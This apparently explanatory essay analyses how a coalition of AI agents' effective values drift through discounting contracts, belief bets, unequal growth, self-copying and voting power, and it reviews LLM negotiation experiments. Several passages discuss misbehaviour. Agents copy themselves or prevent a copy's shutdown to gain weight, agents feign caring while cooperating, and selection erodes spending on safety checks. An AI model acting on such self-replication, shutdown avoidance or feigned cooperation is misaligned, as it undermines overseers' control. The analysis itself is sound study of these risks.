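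Millner and Heal also doubt that the laboratory results show inconsistency, because Jackson and Yariv's planners made one-off choices between fixed streams of benefits. A proper test would let the group receive the first instalment and then ask the planner to choose again. Millner and Heal find better evidence in a 2014 study of household spending by Adams, Cherchye, De Rock and Verriest. The data strongly rejected a model in which couples have one discount factor and constant weights, but gave considerable support to one in which each partner has their own discount factor and the weights change as the formula requires. The couples may therefore have been following efficient plans, although Adams and colleagues interpreted the result as time inconsistency.

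### Whether members would keep to the plan

Freezing the weights can favor members who use up their share early, even though it sounds neutral. In Millner and Heal's example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share within ten years. If the planner then weights the sisters equally again, the planner has to give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, who spends those too. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha.

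A is in Bertha's position. Under the trade in the table, it gives up 33 machines at the start in return for more machines after period 39. If the coalition went back to its starting weights in period 39, A would again have 17 machines, and would have lent machines for 39 periods and got nothing in return.

Millner and Heal think time invariance describes some groups better, especially those whose decision-makers are replaced. Suppose a nation finds oil, and in each generation some citizens care more about their descendants than others do. Each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh, because earlier generations no longer have a say. If owners regularly replaced A and B with new versions that had no stake in the old contract, the coalition might do the same. Its weights would then stay constant, but its long-term plans would keep changing.

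If the members stay the same, the original plan has some protection. Heal and Millner showed that it is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the members will never all agree to replace it. Suppose that in period 50 they found a change that helped one of them and hurt nobody. They could have written that change into the original plan, which would then have been better for one member and no worse for the others. But the original plan was efficient, so no such change can exist. (Heal and Millner called these plans time-inconsistent in 2013, because they had in mind a planner who returns to the starting weights at every date. The plans themselves are the same as the consistent ones in their later paper.)

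This protects the plan only against changes that need everyone's consent, so it doesn't stop a member from leaving. By period 100, B uses about 7 machines even though it owns 50, so it would leave if it could take its machines with it. Under limited commitment, B's weight would stop falling before that point. A would know this in period 0 and lend less.

Even a plan that members can enforce might give its founders too much control. Pitis worries about this because preferences can change, and later decision-makers would be stuck with weights that somebody chose long before. One of the proposed compromises is "historical discounting", in which the coalition mixes a little of the original weights back in at every step. If A and B started with equal weights and mixed in 2% each period, A's weight would level off at about 75%. If they mixed in 10%, it would level off at about 58%. (Both figures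 assume that the coalition as a whole discounts at A's rate, a choice that Pitis's theorem leaves open.)

The founders may lose little. In a version of the work-and-play example where tastes also change over time, mixing in 2% leaves the first decision-maker with 3.198 out of a possible 3.200, and mixing in 10% leaves 3.105. An agent that discounts the far future loses little by giving up control over it. A very patient founder like A would lose more.

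### Betting on different beliefs

Equally patient members may still disagree about what will happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

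If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 27 from the bet and prefers it to an even split.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after it sees the cake can't carry out this policy, because the colour makes no difference to the sum. The robot will give the whole cake to Alice if her share of the weight is above two-thirds, to Bob if his is, and half to each otherwise. Even if it uses the colour to break ties, it can't give both of them an expected 27.

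To find the weights that do work, we can start from the moment before the robot sees anything. Alice judges each policy by her own beliefs and Bob by his, and an efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of those two expectations. Alice's expectation is itself a sum over everything the robot might observe, with each term multiplied by the probability that she gives to that observation. So once the robot has observed o, the only part of the total that it can still affect is

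w1 × P1(o) × E1(U1 | o) + w2 × P2(o) × E2(U2 | o)

where P1(o) is the probability Alice gave to o, E1(U1 | o) is the utility she expects given o, and the other two terms are the same for Bob. This is Critch and Russell's theorem. The robot multiplies each owner's weight by how well that owner predicted what it has seen. If their weights start out equal, a red cake turns them into 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake. With shared beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, which is why Harsanyi's weights stay fixed.

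Modest disagreements can have large effects when they recur. Suppose A thinks each monthly shipment of machines has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and B thinks it has a 60% chance. Every on-time shipment raises A's weight relative to B's by a third, and every late one halves it. If they start with equal weight, A has 95% of it after ten on-time shipments in a row. The cluster then runs weather models because A forecast deliveries better, even though neither agent has gained a better fallback or become a better bargainer.

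The weights change by the same arithmetic as beliefs. In their proof, Critch and Russell treat the robot as a single agent that begins unsure whether it is in Alice's world, where only her utility counts, or in Bob's, where only his does. The weights act as the probabilities of the two worlds. An ordinary agent that learned Alice was a good forecaster would have a reason to trust her forecasts, but this robot also has to care more about what she wants.

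The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) calls this a persistent disagreement. The assumption matters because Bob's willingness to bet is evidence that he knows something about the cake. If Alice took that into account, she might become less sure of her own belief, and the bet would shrink or disappear.

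### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small version of such a robot, which moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. Its first owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Its second owner wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the robot slips to an unintended square on 20% of its moves.

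In the first run the lake wasn't slippery. The robot set off towards goal 2, but each successful move raised the first owner's relative weight, because that owner had given it a probability of 1 and the other had given it 0.8. Eight successes in a row raise that weight about sixfold. At the ninth frame the robot turned round and went to goal 1. In the second run the lake was slippery, and the robot slipped on its first move. The first owner had been certain this couldn't happen, so that owner's weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could have restored it. An agent that might enter a contract like this has a strong reason never to give anything a probability of exactly 0.

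Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner would expect at each point, by simulating 100 runs under that owner's beliefs. In the first run, the second owner expected to do well up to the ninth frame, then the estimate fell sharply. They did this because an owner who sees the robot turn away may be tempted to end the arrangement. *Servant of Many Masters* has a similar caveat, that the contract works only if both sides still honour it after the bets are settled.

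The experiment provides little evidence for anything beyond the mathematics. The robot computed its policy from models it already had, then behaved as the theorem requires. The owners were only sets of numbers, so the experiment couldn't show whether real parties would agree to the contract or keep to it.

### Objections to the bet

In the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, one referee doubted that people would accept such a policy, because they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else, and may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the robot to use. Another referee was more hopeful and thought the scheme would remove the incentive to cheat, since owners do better by supplying a model that predicts well.

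The cake example shows that this hope is too strong. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob reports his beliefs honestly, but Alice pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 and 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, they become 0.5 and 0.9, which is close enough for the robot to cut the cake in half, so she gets half instead of none. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, which is less than he would get without the bet. AI agents might avoid this problem if they could inspect each other's beliefs, but not if they had to rely on each other's reports.

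Pitis objects that the bet is wasteful if the robot knows more than its owners. Alice and Bob each expect 27, a total of 54, but there is only one cake. The winner gets 30 and the loser gets nothing, whereas cutting the cake in half would have given them a total of 40. If the robot knew that the baker had chosen the colour by tossing a coin, it would know that each of them could expect only 15 from the bet. Pitis would therefore rather have the owners share one set of probabilities.

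If the robot can convince them to adopt its beliefs, neither wants the bet any more. But if they don't believe the robot and it cuts the cake in half anyway, each thinks they are 7 units worse off. They might then prefer to buy separate robots. Critch and Russell are most concerned that nations facing the equivalent choice might build competing military AI systems if a shared system looked unattractive. Critch and Russell would presumably accept some waste to prevent an arms race. Pitis's objection is stronger for a coalition whose members have no better alternative.

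Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, gave a different kind of reply. An updateless agent follows whichever policy looked best from the start, across everything it might have observed, rather than revising its beliefs and then deciding what to do. In the discussion of *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post about AI systems that merge by combining their utility functions, Dai suggested that merging systems would use a kind of decision procedure that stays the same after the merger. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory already qualifies, so Critch's argument wouldn't apply to it. Dai set aside uncertainty about mathematical facts that the agents haven't yet worked out, and had not spent much time on the question.

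Dai seems to be right about the form of the merged agent. In Critch and Russell's proof, the robot is equivalent to a single agent with one fixed set of starting probabilities and one fixed utility function. An updateless agent could use these directly and would have no weights to adjust. But it would still give Alice the whole cake if the cake was red, because that was the best policy from the start. An outsider would see the same shift in whose interests it served.

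Updatelessness might help more with enforcement. An ordinary Bob who sees a red cake has reason to back out of the bet if he can. An updateless Bob would keep his side of it if honouring such bets looked like the best policy before he saw the cake.

### Whether a planned shift counts as drift

Whether A and B's contract causes collective value drift depends on the period that the coalition's effective objective covers. If the objective covers everything from the day they signed, it never changes. Millner and Heal proved that changing weights on future utility are equivalent to fixed weights on lifetime utility measured from the start, because nobody can alter the part of a lifetime that is already over. The bet on the cake works the same way, with fixed weights on what Alice and Bob expected before the robot saw the cake. If control passes to A on schedule, the coalition also meets the test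 of whether it would have chosen today's split in advance, since it did choose it.

Someone outside the coalition may care only about what it will do next. Suppose a regulator approves the coalition in period 0, when B has 83 machines, because the protein search looks safe. By period 100, A has 93 machines and nearly all the work is weather modelling. If weather models turned out to be dangerous, B's consent would not reduce the danger. For the regulator's purposes the coalition's values have drifted, and a regulator who knew A's and B's goals but not their discount factors and the contract would have predicted its behaviour poorly.

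The members' consent also means less when drift comes from bets than when it comes from differences in patience. B expected the trade to give it many machines early and few later, and it does. Bob agreed to his bet only because he thought the cake would be green, so when it turns out to be red, he learns that he gave up half a cake because of a mistake. It is harder to call a coalition's later values its founders' values when some founders agreed to them because they misjudged the future.

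In principle, an auditor can separate these planned shifts from shifts in power, because the planned weights depend only on the starting weights, the discount factors, and how well each member's original forecasts have done. An outside offer to B shouldn't affect them. An auditor with the contract and the forecasts could calculate A's weight for any period. If B's share rose above the planned level just after it received a better offer elsewhere, B probably used the offer to reopen the terms.

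## Unequal growth and changing membership

A member with a better outside offer can change a coalition's weights suddenly by threatening to leave. The weights can also change slowly without threats, because some members' resources grow faster than others'. Suppose each member's weight equals its share of the coalition's resources, as would be true of A and B if both had logarithmic utility and each used only its own machines.

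### Selection among members that never change

Let w_i be member i's share of the resources and g_i the rate at which its own resources grow. A share grows at the member's rate minus the rate for the whole coalition, which is the average of all the members' rates weighted by their shares. If we call that average ḡ, member i's weight changes at the rate

w_i(g_i − ḡ)

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to track how common each type becomes in a population.

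Suppose A starts with 10% of the resources and grows at 5% a year, while B starts with 90% and grows at 2%. The average rate is 2.3% at first, so A's share rises by only about 0.27 percentage points a year. B's resources are nine times A's, and that ratio shrinks by 3% a year, so A catches up after ln 9/0.03 years, or about 73. (If growth compounds once a year instead of continuously, it takes 76.)

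A and B also pay jointly for safety checks. A wants to spend 5% of the budget on them, and B wants to spend 20%. Like the couples with logarithmic utility who share the cost of raising children, they spend the average of the two figures, weighted by each agent's power.

| Year | A's weight (%) | Budget spent on safety checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18.5 |
| 25 | 19 | 17.1 |
| 50 | 33 | 15.0 |
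| 73 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 69 | 9.6 |
| 150 | 91 | 6.4 |

Spending on safety falls by almost two-thirds, although neither agent ever wants to spend less on it.

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a general formula for changes in averages like this one. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a few lines. Let z be any trait that a number can describe, and let f be a member's share after the change divided by its share before. Then

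change in average z = Cov(f, z) + E(fΔz)

The first term, which Gardner defines as selection, is the covariance between growth and the trait. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to grow faster. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the members themselves. It is zero for agents with fixed values, and *The Price Equation Program* notes that the covariance is then the whole change. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out that a type's share of the population is itself an average trait, so the replicator equation is also a special case of the Price equation. We get A's equation by giving A a score of 1 and everyone else 0.

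An auditor could use the two terms to separate collective value drift from changes in what members want. If spending on safety checks has fallen from 18.5% to 15% and A's share has risen from 10% to 33%, the first term explains the entire fall. If spending has fallen to 12% for the same change in shares, at least one agent's goals have probably changed.

Gardner reports that some critics think the equation is empty and compare it to a footballer explaining that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing, since it follows from definitions alone, but defends it as a precise account of what selection is. To predict how a coalition will change, we also need to know why some members grow faster and whether their goals have anything to do with it.

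### Which goals make a member grow

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2013 that competition rewards patience, though people often assume it rewards selfishness. The LessWrong commenter had suggested much the same in 2011. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves both need resources first. The altruist wouldn't start by making people happy while the rival expanded unchecked, so the two would behave much alike for a long time. But people who care more about the distant future save more and eventually own most of the wealth.

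A difference in patience alone could produce the growth rates in the table. Suppose machines earn their owners a return of 6% a year. If A spends 1% of its wealth each year and the less patient B spends 4%, A's wealth grows at 5% and B's at 2%. This resembles discounting inside a binding agreement, except that A and B don't have to agree on anything. The change shows up later in what they do than in what they own, because A spends so little of its wealth. A's yearly spending on its own project doesn't pass B's until year 119, 46 years after A becomes the richer of the two.

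Christiano had to explain why history doesn't look like this. Two reasons are that animals, including people, rarely work backwards from a distant goal, and that people can't copy their values precisely into their children. Organisations have the same trouble. A foundation, for example, can grow only by hiring, and over time its staff pull it back towards the values of whoever is available to hire. AI systems might avoid both limits by planning over long periods and making successors with exactly the same goals. One early reply was that agents built to keep their values stable might be less efficient than rivals that let theirs change, and might not survive long enough to benefit.

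Apart from patience, members' goals might not affect growth. If members all planned ahead, cared equally about the future and lost nothing by putting off their goals, they would save the same fraction of their income and invest it equally well, even if their goals differed. The covariance between growth and any goal would then be zero, and the coalition could become a thousand times richer without its weights changing.

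Many goals don't meet this condition. An agent that wants to save a particular forest has to spend its money before the loggers arrive, while one that wants to plant new forests can invest for a century first. An agent that refuses to deceive customers has to pass up some profitable work. An agent that wants machines for their own sake grows no faster than the others while everyone is saving, but grows faster once they start to spend.

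Attitudes to risk can affect growth too. Suppose members can repeatedly stake any number of their machines on a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. An agent with linear utility stakes everything every time, because this gives it the most machines on average. Its chance of having any left after ten gambles is 0.6%. An agent with logarithmic utility stakes a fifth of its machines each time, and over the long run they grow by about 2% per gamble. In a coalition of a few members, the linear ones will almost certainly lose all their machines. But if 1,000 linear members gamble independently, about six would still have machines after ten gambles. Each of the six would have 1,024 times as many as it started with, and together they could dominate the coalition.

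### Patient fanatics and cautious altruists

Christiano drew a hopeful conclusion from the argument about patience. Most selfish desires concern the near future, so they should gradually lose influence, leaving people's long-term wishes for the world to shape the future. Christiano thought a world built on a compromise among those wishes might be 10 times worse than one built on Christiano's own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

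Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests this with the replicator equation. In the favourable case, people who care about the long term and roughly share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population. If their growth rate is 1.5 a year and everyone else's is 1, they reach 60% within ten years. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care about the long term but want something Christiano would find terrible. They start at 0.2% and have a growth rate of 1.8. The first group now peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics already make up about half the population, and then declines.

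These growth rates are invented, and Crawford finds it implausible that either group would stay ahead forever. A group can also become the largest without ever growing the fastest. In another run, ten groups of fanatics take turns growing at a rate of 2 and grow at 0.8 the rest of the time. A group growing steadily at 1.5 comes to outnumber them, because each fanatical group averages only 0.92.

Crawford's fanatics are patient, so they are consistent with the claim that selection favours patience. They are still a problem for the hopeful conclusion, because even if we know the winners will be patient, we know very little about what else they will want.

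Crawford challenges the advantage of patience more directly. People who care about the far future have more reason to worry about doing irreversible harm, or about later finding their values mistaken, so they may hesitate to act drastically. Someone with short-term goals may reshape a whole institution without such worries. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have had effects long after anything Trump was aiming at. How much this matters probably depends on how secure property is. Caution does A little harm if it can save and nobody can take its machines, but if members can seize each other's machines, the one that hesitates may lose everything it has saved.

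The model also doesn't specify how a group grows. Crawford notes that it could describe a new generation replacing an old one, or the same people changing their values. Only replacement could be collective value drift, because collective value drift requires each member's values to stay fixed.

### Competition and cooperation

Competition might favour agents that work well with others. In a keynote at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge questioned the common fear that competition among huge numbers of AI systems would eliminate every value except growth. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the others. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. As a species becomes more common, its rivals gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker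 parties ally against whoever is taking over.

This would change the example of A and B, because A's growth rate would depend on its share. Suppose A grows at 5% a year when its share is close to zero, and its rate falls by half a percentage point for every tenth of the resources it owns. B still grows at 2%. A's share then stops rising at 60%, where both grow at 2%, and B always has some influence over what the coalition does.

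Millidge also argues that human kindness and fairness came from competition, since a group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't. This works only if no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and if agents meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate the best moment to cheat, so that they rely on general rules such as "don't steal". Very capable AI systems might not meet this last condition. Millidge imagines them cooperating while endlessly recalculating when to cheat, and perhaps never finding a good time.

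Several people who replied to the talk objected that cooperating is different from caring. One argued that agents who cooperate because it benefits them will turn on their allies as soon as it stops benefiting them. This is a serious problem for the idea that selection would favour caring agents in a coalition, because while cooperation is beneficial, an agent that only pretends to care grows just as fast as one that does care. The covariance between caring and growth is then zero. Another objection was that a powerful AI may not need partners, because it can use new chips to run copies of itself that get more chips. Millidge accepted that competition produces good values only in some circumstances, and that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out.

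### Newcomers and leavers

A coalition can also grow by recruiting. Millidge suggests that this limits how strange its values can become, because a mind with no interest in paperclips won't join a group that cares only about them. But each new member changes what the group wants.

If a newcomer brings a fraction e of the enlarged coalition's resources, every existing member's weight is multiplied by 1 − e. The coalition's average on any trait moves towards the newcomer's value by e times the gap between the old average and that value. Suppose A and B have 50 machines each and C joins with 25. The weights go from 50% each for A and B to 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. If C wants weather models, as A does, the share of work spent on weather rises from 50% to 60%, even though A's own weight has fallen.

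Price's equation, in the form Gardner gives, can't account for C, because it traces every later member back to exactly one earlier member. An auditor would have to add the effect of newcomers separately.

Departures can change a coalition's values a lot, because one may lead to another. Suppose five members with equal resources want to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the budget on safety checks, and the coalition spends the average, 20%. Each member will leave if spending is 15 or more percentage points below what it wants. The member that wants 40% leaves at once, which lowers the average to 15%. The one that wants 30% then leaves, and the average falls to 10%. The other three stay, so spending has halved even though no member's goals have changed. The others could have kept the first member by giving it more weight, as members do under limited commitment, which would have raised spending.

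### Copies

A software agent can add members to a coalition by copying itself. If the coalition gives every agent equal weight and A starts three copies of itself, A's goal will have four-fifths of the weight and B's will have one-fifth. If the agents bargain instead, Kalai's result on adding players implies that a single copy would raise A's bargaining power to 2/3. A would then get 67 of the 100 machines if neither side would get anything without an agreement.

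Copying doesn't directly increase A's weight if weights depend on resources, because the copies have to share A's machines. Copying may still help A grow if the copies bring in more resources than they use. Preventing the shutdown of one copy helps A as much as starting another, by the definition of fitness in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (2025), which is an individual's births minus its deaths plus one.

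B can copy itself too. If both agents multiply equally, their weights return to their starting values and they have wasted hardware on the extra copies. They could agree to count owners instead of agents, but then they would need to know who owns each agent. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) describes false identities as virtually impossible to detect in open, anonymous settings such as the internet.

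### Votes that don't follow resources

Even if every member's resources are public, influence may not be proportional to them. Suppose A, B and C own 4, 3 and 2 units of hardware, each unit carries one vote, and a majority of the nine votes decides everything. Any two members then have a majority together, but none has one alone. C therefore has as much power as A, which owns twice as much hardware.

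Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced a way to measure this in their 1954 paper, *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They assume that members back a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes take the total past the threshold is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of possible orders in which that member is pivotal. With holdings of 4, 3 and 2, there are six orders, and the second member to join is always pivotal. Each member comes second in two of the six, so each has an index of one third.

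If one unit moves from B to A, the holdings become 5, 2 and 2. A now has a majority alone, so it is pivotal in every order and has an index of 1, while B and C each have an index of 0. If the unit moves from A to C instead, the holdings become 3, 3 and 3, and everyone's index stays at one third.

Under majority rule, steady growth can leave the balance of power unchanged for years and then give one member all of it. Suppose votes are proportional to holdings, A's 4 units grow at 5% a year, and the other two members' combined 5 units grow at 2%. The three members have equal power for more than seven years, until A holds over half of the total and controls every decision.

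A new member can also increase an existing member's power while reducing its share of the votes. In the early council of the European Economic Community, a decision needed 12 votes, and every country except Luxembourg had an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the outcome. *Voting power* explains that Luxembourg would have gained power if another country with one vote had joined.

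A member can also change its power by splitting its votes between two identities. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, three members have two votes each, and one of them splits into two members with one vote each. The effect on its power depends on how many of the six votes a decision needs.

| Votes needed | Index before the split | Combined index after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
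| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a decision needs all six votes, every member has a veto and equal power, so a member that splits into two of the four members has half the power in total. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a member's index, but can reduce it by a much larger factor when there are many members. They also prove that checking whether a helpful split exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though the check is easy when the numbers of votes are small.

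Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, studied how far members' power can differ from their share of the votes when some members have many votes and the rest have one each. Measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, the large members' combined share of power is never more than twice their share of the votes. It comes close to this limit if a single large member has 50 votes, 49 small members have one each, and a decision needs 50 votes. The large member then has just over half the votes and all the power. But there is no limit to how many times smaller the large members' share of power can be than their share of the votes. If one large member has 891 votes, 99 small members have one each, and decisions must be unanimous, the large member has 90% of the votes and 1% of the power.

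These limits depend on how one measures power. The Banzhaf index counts the groups that a member can turn from losing to winning. Using this index, Gafni and colleagues found no upper limit on large members' power relative to their votes. Other researchers have shown that power usually matches votes if holdings vary randomly in certain ways and a decision needs about half the votes. But Gafni and colleagues give examples with a threshold very close to half in which power and votes still differ greatly.

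Neither index accounts for what members want, either. If B and C both care about proteins, they will always vote together and win with 5 of the 9 votes, so A will never get its way despite its index of one third. The index makes more sense if members will join anyone who offers them a good share of the gains. Gafni and colleagues draw a similar distinction in discussing false identities. A party that splits in two and keeps voting as one has no more say over decisions, but it may be able to get a larger share of the gains for its support.

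### Useful entrants whom members refuse

Votes can also change the rules for later votes, so a member may reject a change that would help it now. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) gives the example of an elite that would be better off under a constitutional monarchy than under an absolute one. The elite rejects the change because a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes least.

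The same could happen on the cluster. Suppose A has 5 votes and B has 4, so A decides everything. C offers to join, bringing 3 units, which would give it 3 votes, and software that would make every machine 20% more productive. A majority would then be 7 of 12 votes, so B and C could outvote A and turn the cluster over to their own projects. If A cares enough about how the cluster would then be used, it will turn C away, and everyone will miss out on the 20% gain. A could safely admit C as a nonvoting member if the coalition could bind itself never to give C votes. Otherwise A has to consider who might later want to change that rule.

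Looking ahead can also protect weak members. With holdings of 4, 3 and 2, any two members have enough votes to expel the third and divide its machines equally. But if B helped A expel C, A would have a majority over B and could take everything. C would face the same danger if it helped either A or B expel the other. In each pair the weaker member has a reason to refuse, so all three stay. Acemoglu and his co-authors found more generally that an arrangement can last because the alternatives that enough members would prefer wouldn't themselves last. At the earlier growth rates, this protection would end after a little over seven years, when A would have enough votes to expel the others without help.

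## What experiments with AI agents show

If A and B were language models, A's owner could give it more power over B by replacing it with a model that bargains better or by rewriting its instructions. A could also gain power from a better position, such as having an outside offer, more votes or the right to name the price. Changing A's position is the cleanest test of collective value drift because it leaves the agent unchanged, while a new model or prompt may also change its goals.

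### Better models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) changed the models behind AI agents while keeping the wishes of the agents' owners the same. The company interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, then gave each of them $100 and a Claude agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents traded without consulting their owners. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

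For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

The owners hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A member of a coalition might therefore get worse deals for some time before its owner complained.

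A price affects only how much the buyer pays the seller, so these gains are like those on a straight frontier, where power changes the payment but not the plan. But Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents, so the better model affected who got which goods too.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found that larger models get better deals, both as buyers and as sellers. Their agents haggled over cars, electronics and property using six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. In a wider comparison of nine models, the choice of model mattered far more for sellers than for buyers. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

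When two models bargain, it is hard to tell whether one did well or the other did badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* by having 13 models bargain with the same simulated counterpart in the same 1,800 situations. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain from the deal they won.

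A more capable model doesn't always win more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew whether demand would be high or low bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable buyer did better. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9% of the gains and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3%. Across companies, capability did not reliably predict a model's share. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, was about as good as its rivals at creating value when it bargained with itself, but it kept only 27.3% of the gains when it sold to the best models from Google and OpenAI.

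Models from different companies also seem to have different bargaining habits. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The two copies were equally skilled, so a difference in skill can't explain the uneven splits. Kalai's formula would count these habits as bargaining power, so A's owner could switch to a more capable model and still lose weight in the coalition.

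Some agents weren't capable enough for bargaining theory to apply. Liang and Xu told the agents to reject any deal that would lose them money, but the least capable group of models agreed to such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable group never did. The participation constraint assumes that an agent can tell when it would be better off leaving, but the less capable models often couldn't tell, or could and didn't act on it.

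### New instructions

Liang and Xu also varied the agents' patience by writing a discount factor into each prompt and telling both sides both numbers. When the buyer's was 0.9 and the seller's 0.4, the buyer got 70.9% of the gains. When they swapped the numbers, the buyer got 40.2%. Theory predicts about 91% and 13%, so the split moved in the right direction but only two-fifths as far as predicted. With all nine models, the split was closer to the middle than theory predicts.

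Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experiment's four main factors explained. This sounds decisive, but the four together explained only 15% of all the variation. Someone who knew both discount factors, the model's tier, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer would still predict any single deal badly. (The company that made the model wasn't one of the four.)

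An owner can tell its agent to act more patiently than the owner really is, purely to get better terms. The owner gains power, but its goals stay the same. If the agent takes its goals from its prompt, however, prompting it with a new discount factor gives it a new goal. Whether the coalition's values have drifted therefore depends on whether we count the owners or the agents as its members.

Instructions about style had much less effect. Some employees in Project Deal asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. Tough buyers didn't pay less. Tough sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

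### Whether agents use a stronger position

In late 2025, the evidence suggested that a model's bargaining position had little effect on how it bargained. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The experiment made one side strong or weak by changing its alternatives and time pressure. The table gives the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also included details of the house and its neighbourhood.

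| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

A stronger seller should get a higher price, and a stronger buyer should pay less. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini settled on the same price regardless of which side was strong. GPT-4.1-mini responded to the buyer's strength but not the seller's. With o4-mini, a weak seller got the highest possible price and a strong seller got close to the lowest. Models often conceded faster when they were strong.

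An agent can rationally ignore an outside option that is worse than the deal. But time pressure should matter, and no standard theory predicts that weakness raises a seller's price.

Newer models behave very differently, at least when the rules spell out the payoffs. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then names a price. Nobody else wants the product, so the seller will accept almost any price.

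Buyers who learned that the seller had already adapted the product offered at most $1,000 for it. Sellers predicted this, and none of them adapted the product in 288 games without a contract. Each pair missed a net gain of $4,000. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, 41.5% of sellers in the same situation invested.

One contract gave the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 but let the buyer drop the option and make a new offer. This raised the share of human sellers who invested to 67.2%, but still none of the models invested. When the contract ruled out a new offer, every seller invested. The results were the same when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit. But each game was played only once, so neither side had a future relationship to protect.

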